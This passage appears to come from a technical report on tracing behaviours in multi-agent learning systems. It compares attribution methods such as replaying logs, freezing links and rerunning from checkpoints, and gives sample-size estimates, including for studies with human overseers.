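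Tracing a behaviour is harder in longer chains of agents. When the continuations were split in half, the two halves' rankings of alternative opening messages correlated at 0.64 in a two-agent chain but 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The opening message made little difference to the outcome in the longer chain, so random variation hid the differences between alternatives. From the variances that Chen and colleagues report, it would take about 65 continuations per alternative for the real differences to be as large as the noise.

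Even exact credit assignment doesn't trace a behaviour through a history of mutual training. C3 holds every agent's weights fixed while it compares messages, so it measures what a message was worth to the team at that moment. It leaves out how learning from the message will change the agents and what they will then learn from each other.

### What each method requires

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish |
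|---|---|---|
| Replay without one experience | The log, starting weights and update rule | The effect if later data had stayed the same |
| Reweight the logs | Many runs with the same early history, and action probabilities | The full effect, if the learner affects data only through recorded actions |
| Keep or discard one update | A checkpoint just before it, and independent test data | The update's short-term effect |
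| Freeze one link in the loop | The ability to repeat training | Whether that link is necessary for the behaviour |
| Estimate contributions | Answers, rewards and router probabilities | An agent's value to its current team |
| Replace a message and continue | A complete record of the run and the current models | The message's value to the current team |
| Rerun training from a checkpoint | The saved state of every learner and the environment | The full effect of one experience |

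A developer who has kept only logs can therefore answer far fewer questions than one who has also saved checkpoints. In a system of several learners, the checkpoints must come from the same moment. Restoring one model while its partner keeps what it learned later would create a pair that never existed in training, and that pair could fail for the same reasons that pairs fail in cross-play.

Rerunning training is the most direct test, but it can require a very large number of runs because training is partly random. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one experience changes the average by 0.1 points. A developer would need nearly 1,600 runs with the experience and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing a larger part of the history, such as all the data from one partner, would usually take fewer runs because the effect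 would be bigger.

Researchers can't rerun the training when one of the learners is a human overseer. They could instead randomly assign new overseers to different versions of the model and compare the groups. This would estimate the average effect of working with each version, but it wouldn't show which experience led a particular overseer to stop checking.
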